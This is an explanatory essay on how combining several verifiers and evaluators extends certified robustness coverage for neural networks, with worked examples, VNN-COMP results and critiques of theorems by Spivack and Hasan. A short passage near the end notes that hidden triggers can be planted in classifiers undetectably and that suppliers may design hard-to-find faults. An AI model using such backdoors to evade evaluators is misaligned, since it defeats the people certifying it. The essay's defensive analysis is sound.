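# How redundant evaluators and diverse verification methods extend what can be certified

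## Certificates, verifiers and coverage sets

Certified coverage is the share of claims about a system that an evaluation team can establish, either by proof or by statistical evidence with a stated error rate. It matters wherever people rely on a system too complicated to inspect in full, such as a neural network that reads medical scans. No single method settles every question, so teams combine methods by running several verification programs on one network or having separate groups audit the same product. A second evaluator sometimes lets the team certify claims that the first could not, but it may also just repeat the first one's work, including its mistakes. Some ways of combining two certificates give a weaker guarantee than either gave alone. The theory comes partly from older work in software reliability and statistics, and partly from the last decade of work on verifying neural networks.

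### The claim and the certificate

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each possible label ("cat", "truck") and returns the label with the highest score. For a great many trained classifiers, someone can alter a picture too slightly for the eye to notice and still change the label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. To rule such pictures out for one picture x, we need the following claim about the classifier f:

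For every picture x′ whose pixel values all lie within ε of those in x, f(x′) = f(x).

A claim is one statement to check, so ten thousand pictures give ten thousand claims of this form. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs 32 pixels square, a common choice of ε is 2/255, which lets each of a picture's 3,072 colour values move by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even if the values move only in whole steps, this allows up to 5^3072 versions of each picture, a number with more than 2,000 digits, which is too many to try them all.

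An evaluator is any person, team, program or model that checks claims or looks for faults. One kind of evaluator is a verifier, a procedure that either certifies a claim or returns no certificate. A certificate is evidence that establishes the claim under stated assumptions, either outright or with a stated probability of error. Programs that reason about a neural network's arithmetic produce certificates that establish claims outright. Randomized smoothing produces certificates with a probability of error that the user fixes in advance. It adds random noise to a picture many times, takes a majority vote over the resulting labels, and certifies the classifier defined by that vote.

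A certificate holds only under its assumptions. One for small changes to pixel values does not cover a rotated picture. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate for a confidently wrong answer guarantees only that the answer stays wrong for nearby inputs. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Position*, a useless classifier that returns the same label for every picture and so has every answer certified.

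### Why a missing certificate proves nothing

To check the claim, a verifier can compute, for each rival label, the largest lead m\* that the rival's score could have over the original label's score within the allowed changes. If m\* is negative for every rival, no rival can win and the claim is true. Computing m\* exactly is NP-complete for the common type of network, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Most verifiers therefore compute an upper bound M instead, which is faster to compute and never smaller than m\*. If M is negative for every rival, so is m\*, and the verifier issues its certificate. If M is zero or more, m\* could still be negative or positive.

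A toy example shows how the bound goes wrong. Suppose the score for "cat" is 3 + t and the score for "dog" is 2 + t, where t depends on the pixels and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Cat always wins by exactly 1, so m\* = −1. Interval bound propagation, the kind of verifier that needs the least compute, keeps only the range of each quantity, which is 2 to 4 for cat and 1 to 3 for dog. It then subtracts the lowest cat score from the highest dog score and gets M = 3 − 2 = +1. The two scores can never take those values together because they share the same t, but the ranges don't record this, so the verifier fails to certify a true claim.

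The same thing happens on real networks. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, ran two versions of one verifier on the same network and a single picture of a handwritten 8. The looser version produced negative bounds for eight of the nine rival digits but a bound of +0.0355 for the digit 2, so it returned no certificate. The tighter version lowered that bound to −0.1793 and certified the picture.

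A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if it certifies every true claim, given enough time. Interval bound propagation is sound and incomplete, since its errors all fall on the side of withholding certificates. (Readers who go on to the literature should watch the phrase "false negative". For Maleki and Adibi it means a robust picture that the verifier fails to certify, while in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) it means a violation that the verifier misses, nearly the reverse.)

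An evaluator's coverage set is the set of claims it certifies within its limits on time and access. A complete verifier can certify every true claim given enough time. With a ten-second limit, it has a smaller coverage set than with a thousand-second limit, and either set may omit some true claims.

### Bracketing the truth

Nobody can observe directly how many pictures a classifier handles robustly, but two kinds of evidence close in on the number from opposite sides. Each certificate from a sound verifier adds one picture to those known to be robust. Each successful attack, meaning a search that turns up an adversarial example, removes one for good. If the verifier certifies a share C of the pictures and attacks succeed on a share A, then the true share R satisfies

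C ≤ R ≤ 1 − A.

Under the usual convention, a picture counts as robust only if the classifier also labels it correctly, so a picture it mislabels from the start goes into A.

Ladner and colleagues describe a seven-layer network checked on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures at ε = 2/255. The check used α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that later won the 2026 competition, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. It certified 6,604 pictures and ran out of time on 658. The other 2,738 failed, including 1,646 that the network mislabelled without any alteration. The true share of robust pictures therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, depending on how many of the 658 unresolved pictures are robust.

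The table compares this network with a wider one from the same test and with two networks from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). For the last two, the upper bound comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of attack programs.

| Network (CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255) | Certified | Upper bound | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 66.04% | 72.62% | 6.58 |
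| Wider seven-layer | 60.28% | 74.61% | 14.33 |
| "Student" | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| "Teacher" | about 0% | 72.41% | about 72 |

Of the first two networks, the narrower one has a certified share almost six points higher. This shows that it is easier to certify, but not that it is more robust. The two networks' brackets overlap, and the wider network could be more robust by up to 8.57 points.

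The "teacher" is a starker case. Melis and colleagues trained it on adversarial examples, which makes a network hard to fool but also hard to verify. They then trained the "student" to imitate it while keeping the student's interval bounds tight. The teacher withstood AutoAttack on more pictures than the student did, yet its certified share is given as "about 0%". Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent properties, and the teacher may well be robust without being certifiable. The evidence for the "about 0%" figure is only that the verifier certified none of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, a certifiable share as high as 26% would still be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level.

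### Certifying claims and finding faults

People use "coverage" to mean two things. A verifier's coverage is the share of claims it certifies, which we can calculate because we can count the claims. The coverage of an attack program, or of a red team (people whose job is to break a system), is the share of existing faults it finds. We usually can't calculate this share because we don't know how many faults exist.

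The two kinds of evaluator are also conclusive in opposite directions. An attack that produces an adversarial example disproves the claim, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier on the picture. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes a failed attack as showing only that no adversarial example has been found yet.

The value of a search that finds no fault depends on d, the probability that the search finds a fault when there is one. If d is known to be at least 0.95, a false claim passes the search at most 5% of the time, so "no fault found" can serve as a certificate with that error rate. If d is unknown, the result certifies nothing, however long the search ran.

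Long searches can have a low d. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at 260 places chosen in advance, one per test case, and to work correctly elsewhere. They then ran AutoAttack and a second attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks found a counterexample in 54 of the 260 cases (21%) and missed it in the other 206. They also found none in 260 further cases with no planted fault. So of the 466 claims that survived the attacks, at least 206 (44%) were false.

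That figure is not an estimate for ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues designed the faults to be hard to find. It does show that search effort is a poor guide to d. The detection rate also varied widely between searches and systems. Verifiers usually run a quick attack before the slower proof, and most combinations of tool and network type falsified none of the 206 surviving cases. But one configuration of α,β-CROWN averaged 65% on two networks of a particular design, which had eleven cases between them. A rate measured on one kind of network may therefore be badly wrong for another.

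In some settings d follows from the design of the test. For example, a classifier might be tested on 3,000 altered pictures drawn at random from the allowed range and keep its label on all of them. A classifier that fails on more than 0.1% of the range would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the result is a proper certificate. But it certifies only that failures are rare, which is weaker than the original claim that there are none. The difference is large because small adversarial changes seldom occur by chance and an attacker does not draw at random.

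### A second check, and a check that reaches further

The lower end of the bracket is valid only if the verifier is sound, and a sound algorithm can have an unsound implementation. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier certification programs were unsound in ways that an attacker could exploit. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. If a verifier certifies false claims, they inflate its coverage set, and the certified share is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

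The standard protection is redundancy, which means having more than one evaluator check the same claim. Aircraft designers similarly install three flight computers so that two can outvote a faulty third. If each of two verifiers would wrongly certify a given false claim one time in a hundred, and their errors are independent, both will certify it one time in ten thousand.

Independence between verifiers is hard to achieve. On two of their networks, Zhou and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, both certified the same ten false claims. Both tools computed their bounds with the same software library, which mishandled a certain type of layer. The library's developers have since fixed the fault, but until then, using NeuralSAT to double-check α,β-CROWN would not have revealed these errors. A third verifier, PyRAT, certified none of the ten claims, but it found no counterexamples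 either. Its results alone would not have exposed the problem, because a verifier can fail to certify a true claim. A redundant check exposes an error only when it produces a counterexample, so the competition's organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation.

Evaluators are diverse when they differ in which claims they can certify or which faults they miss. As the shared library shows, diversity makes a second check worth having. It also lets a team certify new claims, which redundancy cannot do. For example, a team might have two verifiers and ten pictures, all of them robust. Verifier A certifies pictures 1 to 6 and verifier B certifies 4 to 8. Pictures 4, 5 and 6 get a second check, which guards against error but adds nothing to coverage. B extends coverage to pictures 7 and 8, which A alone would have left open. If the team accepts a certificate from either verifier,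 which is the union rule, it certifies eight pictures instead of six, but five of the eight depend on a single verifier. If it requires both verifiers to agree, every certified picture has a second check, but the team certifies only three.

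## When another verifier extends what is certified

In the ten-picture example, verifier B added pictures 7 and 8 because A had left them undecided. The general condition for such a gain is slightly more complicated and easy to misstate. Meeting it does not bring a team any closer to certifying everything.

### The union rule

Suppose a team has n sound verifiers with coverage sets C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. Under the union rule, the team certifies

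U = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ,

which contains every claim that at least one member certifies. The team is sound as well, since each of its certificates comes from a member that never certifies a false claim. (A single unsound member spoils this, because the team accepts that member's false certificates along with the rest.)

Strict extension means that U contains more claims than the largest of the members' sets. With a finite list of claims, this happens exactly when no member's coverage set contains all the others. The proof has two halves:

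- Suppose one set, Cₖ, contains all the others. Then U = Cₖ, and the team certifies exactly what member k certifies alone.
- Suppose no set contains all the others. Take a member with the largest set and call that set Cₖ. Some colleague must certify a claim outside Cₖ. U contains that claim as well as everything in Cₖ, so the team certifies at least one claim more than its best member.

The gain is the number of claims that the best member does not certify but at least one other member does. The condition guarantees only that this number is at least one. For an infinite family of claims, comparing sizes no longer works, but the same argument shows that U strictly contains every member's set.

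The table shows four ways in which three verifiers might cover eight claims, all of them true.

| Arrangement | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | Team certifies | Gain over best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0 |
| Nested | 1–5 | 1–4 | 1–2 | 1–5 | 0 |
| Partly overlapping | 1–5 | 4–6 | 5–7 | 1–7 | 2 |
| Partly overlapping, with an idle member | 1–5 | 4–7 | 3 and 6 | 1–7 | 2 |

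In the nested row, all three sets differ, but the second and third verifiers add nothing to the first. Nesting is common, for instance when the same deterministic program runs under a short and a long time limit. Maleki and Adibi ran two versions of one verifier on the handwritten 8. These also nest if the tighter bound is never above the looser one and the tighter version has time to finish. The looser version can then save computing time on easy pictures, but it can't add coverage.

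The partly overlapping sets gain two claims even though all three verifiers certify claim 5. Overlap doesn't reduce coverage.

In the last row, neither C₁ nor C₂ contains C₃, since C₁ lacks claim 6 and C₂ lacks claim 3. The third verifier still adds nothing, because the first two together already certify both claims. To tell whether a new verifier helps, one has to compare its coverage set with the union of the existing verifiers' sets, not just with each set separately. The same comparison with the union applies when choosing verifiers under a budget.

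### Spivack's theorems

The technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack gives a version of this result in *Why Diversity Is Not Just Good — It Is Structurally Necessary* for what he calls homogeneous teams, whose members all have the same coverage set. He states that such a team cannot strictly improve its certified coverage "under any admissible protocol", where a protocol is a rule for turning the members' findings into the team's.

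The theorem depends heavily on the word "admissible", which, as Spivack explains in *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge*, means that an institution never endorses claims it hasn't verified. For a team, the natural reading is that it may certify a claim only if at least one member has certified it. On that reading, the union rule is the most permissive admissible protocol, and a quorum rule is stricter. The entire proof is that if every member certifies the same set S, an admissible team can certify nothing outside S, so it can't certify more than any one member does. Protocols in which members build on each other's partial results can certify claims that no member certifies alone, and the theorem on this reading doesn't apply to them.

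Spivack's other result is that if claims fall into k kinds and each role certifies only one kind, a team needs at least k different roles to certify everything. With fewer, at least one kind has nobody to certify it. For example, a hospital buying a scan-reading product might want certificates for the classifier's stability, the secrecy of patient records and the reliability of the surrounding software. If each available specialist can certify only one of these, the hospital needs three kinds of specialist, and hiring more classifier experts won't cover the other two certificates.

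The bound holds only if each role can certify just one kind of claim. A single firm able to certify both secrecy and software reliability would reduce the number of roles needed to two. Spivack describes the bound as "computable from the structure of the claim domain", but it also depends on what each evaluator can certify. Anyone can split the same claims into thirty kinds, but thirty roles are then necessary only if no evaluator can handle two of those kinds. Even k roles may not be enough, since a specialist may certify only some of the claims in their field.

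A team can certify more than any of its members when no single member's coverage set contains all the others. Some of Spivack's wording is looser than the theorems. In one place he writes that only teams with "genuinely non-overlapping coverage sets" can improve on their members, but the partly overlapping sets in the table also do so. Elsewhere, in *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, he defines diverse teams as those with "non-identical coverage sets" and states that they can certify more than any individual member. That is true of some such teams, but not of those with nested sets, which are also non-identical.

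Both results follow from the definitions in a few lines, and a reader can check them without Spivack's papers. He reports that he has also proved them in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Such a check is strong evidence that the results follow from the definitions, but no evidence that the definitions describe real courts, regulators or AI companies. It therefore doesn't support his claim that the separation of powers is "theorem-mandated". In the abstract of a survey for AI researchers, Spivack cautions that the survey's remarks about AI are not additional theorems unless marked as such.

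The work is self-published. Spivack's index, *Table of Contents*, links to copies on Zenodo, an open repository, and to code on GitHub, but lists no journal, conference or peer review. The papers behind these results, *Epistemic Agency Under Diagonal Constraints* and *Institutions Under Diagonal Constraints*, belong to a series of 93 in which Spivack also claims to derive the structure of particle physics and a theory of consciousness. The coverage results don't depend on those claims.

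### A finite team is itself one verifier

Spivack also states that no single institution can be total (reach a verdict on every claim), sound and complete for claims about sufficiently expressive systems. He concludes that a plurality of institutions is structurally required. But plurality doesn't remove the obstacle, because a finite team under the union rule is itself one verifier. A computer can run the members in turn, one step each, and issue a certificate as soon as any member does. So whatever a finite team of sound, computable verifiers can do, a single sound, computable verifier can do too. Spivack defines an institution as a protocol with roles, so his theorem already covers organisations with many roles.

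(A theorem about one particular method is different. Interval bound propagation fails on the cat-and-dog example from earlier, but a team that includes a tighter verifier need not.)

The standard way to find a true claim that a given team misses comes from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any team that checks claims of the form "this program never prints the word LEAK", a programmer can write a program D that contains the code of all the team's verifiers and a copy of its own code. D runs the team on the claim "D never prints LEAK". If the team certifies the claim, D prints LEAK, and otherwise it prints nothing.

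If the team certifies the claim, then D prints LEAK, so the claim is false and some member of the team is unsound. A sound team therefore never certifies the claim. Then D never prints LEAK, so the claim is true and the team fails to certify a true claim.

This argument also shows how to extend the team. A new verifier that certifies only this claim is sound, and adding it makes the team's coverage set strictly larger. The programmer can then write a new program, D′, which contains the enlarged team's code, and the team will miss a true claim about D′ in the same way. The team can always be extended again to cover that claim. Automating the process doesn't produce a team that certifies every true claim, because a program that keeps adding verifiers forever is itself a single verifier and misses a claim of its own.

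Each extension also requires anyone who accepts the new certificate to trust something more than they did before. We know D's claim is true only because we assumed the original team was sound, which the team itself cannot certify.

### What a complexity argument leaves possible

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues for a different kind of limit, which depends on how much information a single case contains. Each case is a string of bits x that encodes an input, the system's output and a policy. For a self-driving car, these might be a traffic scene, a braking command and a minimum stopping distance. P(x) is the statement that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a sound formal theory T, a system of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can list. T must also be able to express statements about Kolmogorov complexity.

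The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. For a record of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record will print it.

Hasan assumes that compliant cases are plentiful, meaning that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. With d = 3, at least one string in eight complies. There are fewer than 2^(m−3) programs shorter than m − 3 bits, so they can't print all the compliant strings, and at least one compliant string has a complexity of m − 3 or more. Since m can be as large as we like, compliant cases exist at arbitrarily high complexity.

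The main theorem is that, once n is large enough, T proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

Suppose T did prove such a statement. A program could then list T's proofs until it found a proof that K(x) > n for some x, and print that x. The program needs a fixed number of bits to describe T and the search, plus a number of bits that grows only like log n to specify n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, a program of little more than 10,000 bits would print x. But T is sound, so K(x) > n is true and every program that prints x must be longer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

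The theorem is right, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant cases above any given complexity. T cannot prove that x is complex, as Gregory Chaitin had already established in 1974. The argument does not depend on P(x), so T may still be able to prove P(x) without proving that x is complex.

A simple policy shows the gap. Suppose the system's output includes a speed from 0 to 255, stored in eight bits, and the policy is that the speed must not exceed 127. Half of all possible combinations of scene and output comply, so compliant cases are as plentiful as Hasan requires, and some of them are extremely complex. A verifier can still certify all of them by checking that the eight-bit number is at most 127. The same is true of any policy that a program can decide case by case. T is bound to miss compliant cases only if no program can list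 them all, as with the programs that never print LEAK. That limit follows from an argument like Turing's, not from the complexity of x.

Hasan recommends "proof-carrying" systems, which attach to each output a proof that it complies. This can be a good design, because checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one. But it doesn't avoid the supposed limit. In Hasan's framework, a case is certifiable if a proof exists in T, whoever finds it, so having the system supply the proof doesn't change which cases are certifiable.

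### Finding a leak and certifying that there is none

A policy that is easy to check on one input may be very hard to certify for all inputs. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study this for language models that hold secrets, such as passwords or patient records in their training data. They fix the model, the set of allowed prompts, the rule for choosing output words, and a "judge" program that decides whether an output counts as a leak. The claim to certify is that no allowed prompt makes the model leak.

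Suppose first that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. As with an adversarial example, anyone can confirm a reported leak by running the model once and applying the judge. Certifying that no leaking prompt exists is much harder, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^94 prompts of twenty tokens.

Trying all the prompts would settle the claim, so it is decidable, unlike some claims about arbitrary programs. The obstacle is the amount of work. Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether a leak exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Certifying that there is no leak is co-NP-complete, which means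 it is among the hardest problems in which every "no" has such evidence. Here, that evidence is a leaking prompt, but nobody knows of short evidence that always exists for "yes".

The proof builds an artificial model around a logical formula. Each prompt assigns true or false to every variable in the formula, and the model prints the secret exactly when that assignment makes the formula true. Certifying that no prompt makes the model print the secret therefore means proving that no assignment makes the formula true, which is a co-NP-complete problem. So no sound and complete verifier can check short certificates in polynomial time unless NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

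A fixed team of polynomial-time verifiers is itself a polynomial-time verifier, so if the team is sound and NP ≠ co-NP, it misses some models that never leak. It must miss infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, adding a lookup table of those models would make the team complete.

Most deployed language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different outputs. The natural claim to certify is that no prompt leaks with a probability above some threshold, say 1%. A single observed leak doesn't disprove this claim, because it shows only that the probability is above zero. To evaluate even one prompt exactly, a verifier may have to count the random choices that lead to a leak, and Feng and Stiller place this certification problem in a class thought to be even harder than co-NP. The extra difficulty disappears if the model first computes a table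 of probabilities for complete outputs and then randomly draws one output from it, because a verifier can add up the probabilities of the leaking outputs.

Restricting the model's design can make certification easy. Language models use a step called attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the tokens in the prompt. In the simplest case that Feng and Stiller analyse, a model with fixed output choices takes just one such average and leaks when the score

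f = β + A/B

is positive. Here β is a constant, A and B are each a sum of one contribution per token, and B is always positive. Multiplying by B shows that f is positive exactly when βB + A is positive, and this quantity is also a sum of one contribution per token. To find its highest possible value, a verifier picks the token with the largest contribution at each position. If there are twenty positions with two possible tokens each, there are 1,048,576 prompts, but the verifier needs to look at only forty contributions. If even the highest value isn't positive, no prompt leaks.

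Feng and Stiller extend this method to models that process short stretches of the prompt before taking the average. But with two successive layers of attention over the whole prompt, certification can become co-NP-complete again. Current large language models have many layers, so the easy case doesn't cover them.

The researchers also measured how much a limited audit misses. They planted secrets in models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts per secret. At least one prompt leaked the secret in 30 pairings of a secret with a model version. An audit of 256 random prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of those pairings. Such an audit tries one prompt in sixteen, so it misses a single leaking prompt 94% of the time and misses all of fourteen leaking prompts about 40% of the time.

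Running all 4,096 prompts settles the claim for those prompts, but only for the way the model was run. On one of 48 pairings with fine-tuned models (models given additional training), Feng and Stiller got a different verdict when they ran prompts in batches than when they ran them one at a time.

### What the limits mean in practice

These theorems concern families of claims with no upper limit on size. A team checking 10,000 pictures has a finite list, which a complete verifier would finish given enough time. That time may be too long in practice, but the theorems don't predict how long a particular network will take, so the team has to run the verifiers to find out how many claims they can certify. For instance, exact verification of robustness is NP-complete, yet α,β-CROWN settled 92% of the pictures that the seven-layer network described earlier labelled correctly. The artificial models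 in hardness proofs encode difficult logical formulas, and a network trained to recognise trucks needn't contain such formulas.

The worst case deserves more attention when a system's builder has a reason to deceive the evaluators. Someone who wants to hide a fault can design a hard case, as Zhou and colleagues did when they built their benchmark. Feng and Stiller also cite earlier work showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a hidden trigger can be planted in a classifier so that no efficient test can detect it. A team that inspects a supplier's model therefore has less reason to be reassured by results on ordinary networks than a team that trained the model itself.

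The limits also give buyers reason to distrust certain promises. A company that claims its tool can certify every leak-free model quickly and without error is claiming to have settled a famous open problem in an unexpected direction. A more credible company would state which models and prompts its tool can handle. Developers can widen that range by building models that are easier to certify, as Melis and colleagues did with their "student" network. They can also narrow the claim. If a service accepts only 4,096 fixed prompts, a verifier can check every one, which is impossible if the service accepts free text.

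## Running several verifiers on one neural network

Two sound verifiers can certify different images because each simplifies the network in its own way. Running both may certify more images or save computing time. The time limit for each verifier largely determines which benefit a team gets.

### How a relaxation works

A neural network alternates between weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. The most common non-linear step is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. After several layers, the set of outputs that a slightly altered picture can produce has a very complicated shape. A relaxation replaces this set with a simpler, larger one that contains it, and a computer can find the rival label's highest possible lead over the larger set. This is an upper bound on the lead the rival can actually reach, like the M introduced earlier, and the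 verifier issues its certificate if the bound is negative for every rival.

Suppose that a and b can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and that a rival's lead is

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) − 2.5.

The two ReLU terms never add up to more than 2, so the largest possible lead is −0.5 and the claim is true. Three kinds of verifier give three different bounds:

- Interval bound propagation notes that each ReLU can output at most 2. It ignores the fact that they can't both do so at once and gets a bound of 4 − 2.5 = +1.5.
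- A linear relaxation encloses each ReLU in a triangle. If s is the number going in and z the number coming out, it requires z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z ≤ (s + 2)/2. The two upper limits add up to a + 2, which is at most 3, so the bound is +0.5.
- A semidefinite relaxation also uses products. The conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0 describe a ReLU exactly, but the product makes the exact problem hard. The relaxation treats every product of two quantities as a new variable and requires the table of products to be "positive semidefinite", a condition that every table of genuine products meets. The two ReLU terms can then add up to at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so the bound is about −0.09 and the verifier certifies the claim.

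The tighter bound takes a long time to compute because the table of products is large. For a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the table has 1,285 rows and columns and contains more than 800,000 different products. On a network of that size, Maleki, Adibi and their co-authors Rushendra Sidibomma and Reza Samavi needed about 35 minutes of semidefinite computation for each of the nine rival labels of a digit image.

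### Running the cheap verifier first

Maleki and Adibi's method, Cascading Robustness Verification, uses the expensive verifier only on pictures that a cheaper one has failed to certify. It works as follows:

1. Put the verifiers in order of cost, using the same order for all pictures.
2. Run the cheapest verifier on a picture.
3. If it certifies the picture, stop and go on to the next picture.
4. If it doesn't, run the next verifier, and continue until one of them certifies the picture or none is left.

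The method labels a picture that passes through every stage "non-robust", although "undecided" would be more accurate.

This is the union rule with an early stop. Each stage adds only pictures that no earlier stage certified, so with N pictures and t verifiers the certified share is

|C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₜ| / N.

That share is at least as large as the best member's and at most the sum of all the members' shares. The order of the verifiers does not affect it, provided that each verifier's time limit does not depend on its position.

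The order does affect the cost. If verifier j takes an average time Tⱼ per picture, the total is

N·T₁ + (N − |C₁|)·T₂ + (N − |C₁ ∪ C₂|)·T₃ + …

In one of Maleki and Adibi's tests, the linear verifier certified 42% of the pictures, and the semidefinite verifier took 329 minutes per picture. They don't report the linear verifier's time because it was so much shorter, so we can treat it as zero. Running the semidefinite verifier alone on 100 pictures would take about 548 hours. The cascade runs it only on the 58 pictures that the linear verifier couldn't certify, which would take about 318 hours. Running the linear verifier first would save time as long as it took less than about 138 minutes per picture (0.42 × 329).

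A stage that certifies little makes the cascade slower. Maleki and Adibi also split the semidefinite verifier into three versions, each with more constraints than the one before. In the hardest setting these took 18, 66 and 156 minutes per picture and certified 0%, 22% and 22%. Running them in sequence costs

18 + 66 + 0.78 × 156 ≈ 206 minutes,

which is 32% more than running the slowest version alone. (One of the paper's tables lists this difference as a speed-up.) The middle version alone would have produced as many certificates in 66 minutes.

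Pictures that no verifier can certify take the most computation, since they go through every stage. A quick attack at the start can remove many of them. In the same setting, attacks succeeded on 58% of the pictures and the linear verifier certified 14%. Running both first would leave 28% of the pictures for the semidefinite verifier, instead of the 86% left by the linear verifier alone.

### What the cascade certified

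Maleki and Adibi tested the cascade on two networks with 500 hidden units each, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square. LP-NN was trained to do well under a linear relaxation, and Grad-NN was trained with a method based on semidefinite programming. Here ε is a fraction of the range from black to white. The last column gives the share of pictures on which the attack failed, which is the most that any sound verifier could certify.

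| Network | ε | Linear | Semidefinite | Cascade | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN | 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% |
| Grad-NN | 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Grad-NN | 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% |
| Grad-NN | 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| LP-NN | 0.10 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| LP-NN | 0.15 | 80% | 84% | 84% | 88% |
| LP-NN | 0.20 | 78% | 66% | 82% | 84% |
| LP-NN | 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 78% |

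At ε = 0.1 the cascade certifies no more than the semidefinite verifier does alone, so its only benefit is saving time. The average time per picture falls from 329 minutes to 191 on Grad-NN and 59 on LP-NN. These averages equal what the formula for average time gives when the linear verifier's time is set to zero, so they look calculated rather than measured.

The paper's opening example is Grad-NN at ε = 0.25, where the cascade certifies 36% of the pictures and the semidefinite verifier 22%. Maleki and Adibi say the semidefinite verifier should in principle have matched the cascade, but its solver failed to converge on some pictures. The cascade's gain therefore comes from these solver failures, and a better solver might remove it. The 36% is exactly the sum of the semidefinite verifier's 22% and the looser verifier's 14%, so the two certified no picture in common. It is odd that the solver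 failed on every picture the looser verifier certified, and the paper doesn't explain it.

The LP-NN rows call for more caution. For every ε, the paper reports the same certified share and the same average time, to a hundredth of a minute, for the semidefinite verifier on both networks. Two separately trained networks would be very unlikely to match this closely.

The experiment is also small. All the shares are even percentages, which suggests a sample of about 50 pictures. If so, the rise from 22% to 36% is seven pictures. The networks have a single hidden layer, and the cascade contains only two different verifiers. Maleki and Adibi left out the leading verifiers, arguing that including them would mainly confirm the theorem.

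The results give a team a practical reason to run more than one relaxation on a network someone else trained. At ε = 0.1, the linear verifier certified 82% of the images on LP-NN, the network trained for linear relaxations, but only 42% on the other network. A team that used only the linear verifier would have concluded that LP-NN was far more robust, although the cascade certified 88% on each.

### Complete verifiers differ in speed

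Both verifiers in the cascade are incomplete. A complete verifier usually also starts from a relaxation, but when the bound is too loose, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

In the example with a and b, the linear relaxation fails with a bound of +0.5. The verifier can then split the problem on the sign of a + b. If a + b is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero and the bound falls to −0.5. If a + b is zero or more, the bound is still +0.5, so the verifier splits this case again on the sign of a − b. Both new cases give −0.5. Every case now has a negative bound, so the verifier certifies the claim.

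A network with k undecided ReLUs can require up to 2^k cases, so the method may take far too long. With unlimited time and memory, every sound and complete verifier that can handle a network would certify every true claim about it. Combining such verifiers can therefore extend coverage only because time and memory are limited.

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, shows how much the available time matters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times for its 186 claims ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

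Two of these tools would have complemented each other under a much shorter time limit. In the competition's table of running times, ACAS Xu claims 45 to 54 include six false claims and four true ones. α,β-CROWN refuted each false claim in under half a second but took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds to prove each true one. PyRAT proved each true claim in under two seconds but took longer than that on five of the false ones. With a two-second limit, α,β-CROWN would have settled six claims, PyRAT five, and the two together all ten.

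Running both tools isn't always the better choice. With a limit of two seconds each, they can take up to four seconds per claim, while α,β-CROWN alone settles all ten claims in 2.5 seconds. The two-second limit is also artificial, since these times leave out several seconds of start-up. A comparison should give the combined tools and the best single tool the same total computing time. Otherwise, an apparent gain from diversity may come only from the extra time.

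### The 2026 competition

These times come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs each tool on cloud computers of equal cost. In the competition, an instance is a claim about a particular network together with a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances. In 2026 the main part had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and a second part had six benchmarks with 245 instances.

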